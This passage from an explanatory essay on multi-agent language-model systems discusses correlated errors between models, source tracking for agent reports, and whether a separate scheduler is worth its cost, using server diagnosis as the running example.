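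Mixing models helped, but only modestly. Across four families of small models, the correlation was 0.68 within a family and 0.40 between families. At 0.40, ten agents are equivalent to about 2.2 independent ones. Giving copies of one model different roles, such as sceptic or domain expert, cut the correlation from 0.60 to 0.44 without reducing accuracy. This gives some support to the expert personas in systems like Han and Zhang's. All these figures come from questions about common misconceptions, where models that learned from similar text are especially likely to share mistakes.

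Larger surveys also found correlated errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they picked the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time, compared with 33 percent for random guessing. More accurate models shared more of their errors, even when different companies had built them. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), different models' forecasting errors had a correlation of 0.77. Three such models are equivalent to about 1.2 independent forecasters by the formula above, or 1.3 by the paper's own estimate.

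Shared errors also weaken any agent whose job is to check the others. When Kim and colleagues graded models against another model's answers, the less accurate models scored too high, because a wrong answer counted as right whenever the grading model had made the same mistake.

The correlation varies widely with the task. *The Interaction Tax* (2026) reports correlations between three models' scores over repeated runs. They were between 0.38 and 0.50 for finding a short route through 100 cities, but negative for a task about molecules, so one model tended to do well where another did badly. A designer would have to measure the correlation for server faults before relying on it.

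Different evidence may matter more than different models. In *Epistemic Sybil Resistance*, Bara (2026) had a small model read made-up company memos and estimate a revenue figure from each. Bara combined the estimates into a range that should contain the true figure 95 percent of the time. The table shows how often the range contained the true figure when the calculation treated the estimates as independent and when it accounted for which memo each came from.

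| Reports | Memos | Treated as independent | Source taken into account |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 1 | 40.0% | 86.0% |
| 16 | 16 | 92.7% | 92.7% |

With one memo and 32 reports, the figure for treating the reports as independent fell to 26.3 percent. With a separate memo for each report, treating them as independent did no harm, even though the same model had written them all. Copies of one model can therefore be useful contributors if each examines something different, which is the best reply to the objection from shared models. This agrees with the experiments in which groups gained most when each agent held different facts. For the server, one agent could read the logs, another could measure the disk and a third could query the database.

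Bara also tested whether a program could tell from the reports alone which ones shared a source, by grouping reports with similar explanations. Rewording the explanations changed the apparent number of sources by 1.4 on average, while raising the true number from one to four changed it by only 0.04. An agent therefore has to record a report's source on the board when it writes the report, because a program may not be able to recover the source later. *CauProphet* applies a simple rule of this kind, allowing each source episode to contribute at most one claim about a given causal relation. Under this rule, the wrong log would count once against the server's disk, however many agents had read it.

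### Separate control is worth its cost

A language model can read a list of possible tests and choose one fairly well, so a separate controller like Hearsay-II's scheduler is worth adding only if its advantages over the model justify the computation it uses.

Stronger models make better use of a structured record. Takahara and Mizoguchi ran one task three times with each of three models of different strength. GPT-5.5 proposed an average of 14.7 hypotheses per run and settled all of them. GPT-5.4 mini proposed 6.7 and left 36 percent open, and GPT-4.1 proposed 4.0 and in one run attached no evidence to any of them. But stronger models may also need less outside help. GPT-5.4 gained nothing from Murphy's belief state, and the Hearsay-II group thought that interpreted control was worth its overhead only until someone found a good enough direct method. A model that has learned to diagnose servers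 is arguably such a method.

In both of these systems, the model that did the reasoning also chose the next step, so their results don't show what a separate controller would have added. Ordinary code enforced some rules, such as the thresholds for supporting or refuting a hypothesis. These rules use almost no computing, and they still hold when the model is overconfident or reaches a conclusion too quickly. A language-model controller uses far more computing, although Han and Zhang's controller saved tokens overall, with little effect on accuracy.

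Running one model several times can also work better than coordinating several agents. *The Interaction Tax* compares MAgICoRe, a method in which several agents refine a solution together, with running a model several times separately and keeping the best result. On the route through 100 cities, MAgICoRe's routes were 5 percent longer with Gemini and 7 percent longer with GPT-4o. Separate attempts do well on this task because a program can measure every route instantly. Three diagnoses of a live server can't be scored that way, because each test takes time and some would take the server offline. The order of the tests therefore matters more.

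Even so, the choice in the example is easy. Fetching the log from the right machine takes seconds, tracing the memory leak might take an hour, and testing the disk thoroughly would interrupt the service. Any competent model would fetch the log first, and a simple rule could require a person's approval before the disk test. A scheduler would be more useful if forty agents were diagnosing two hundred servers and all wanted the same diagnostic tool, because no single agent would see enough of the work to decide whose test should run next. To find out whether the scheduler was worth adding, an experimenter would have to keep the model, the record and the amount of computation the same and change only what chooses the next test.
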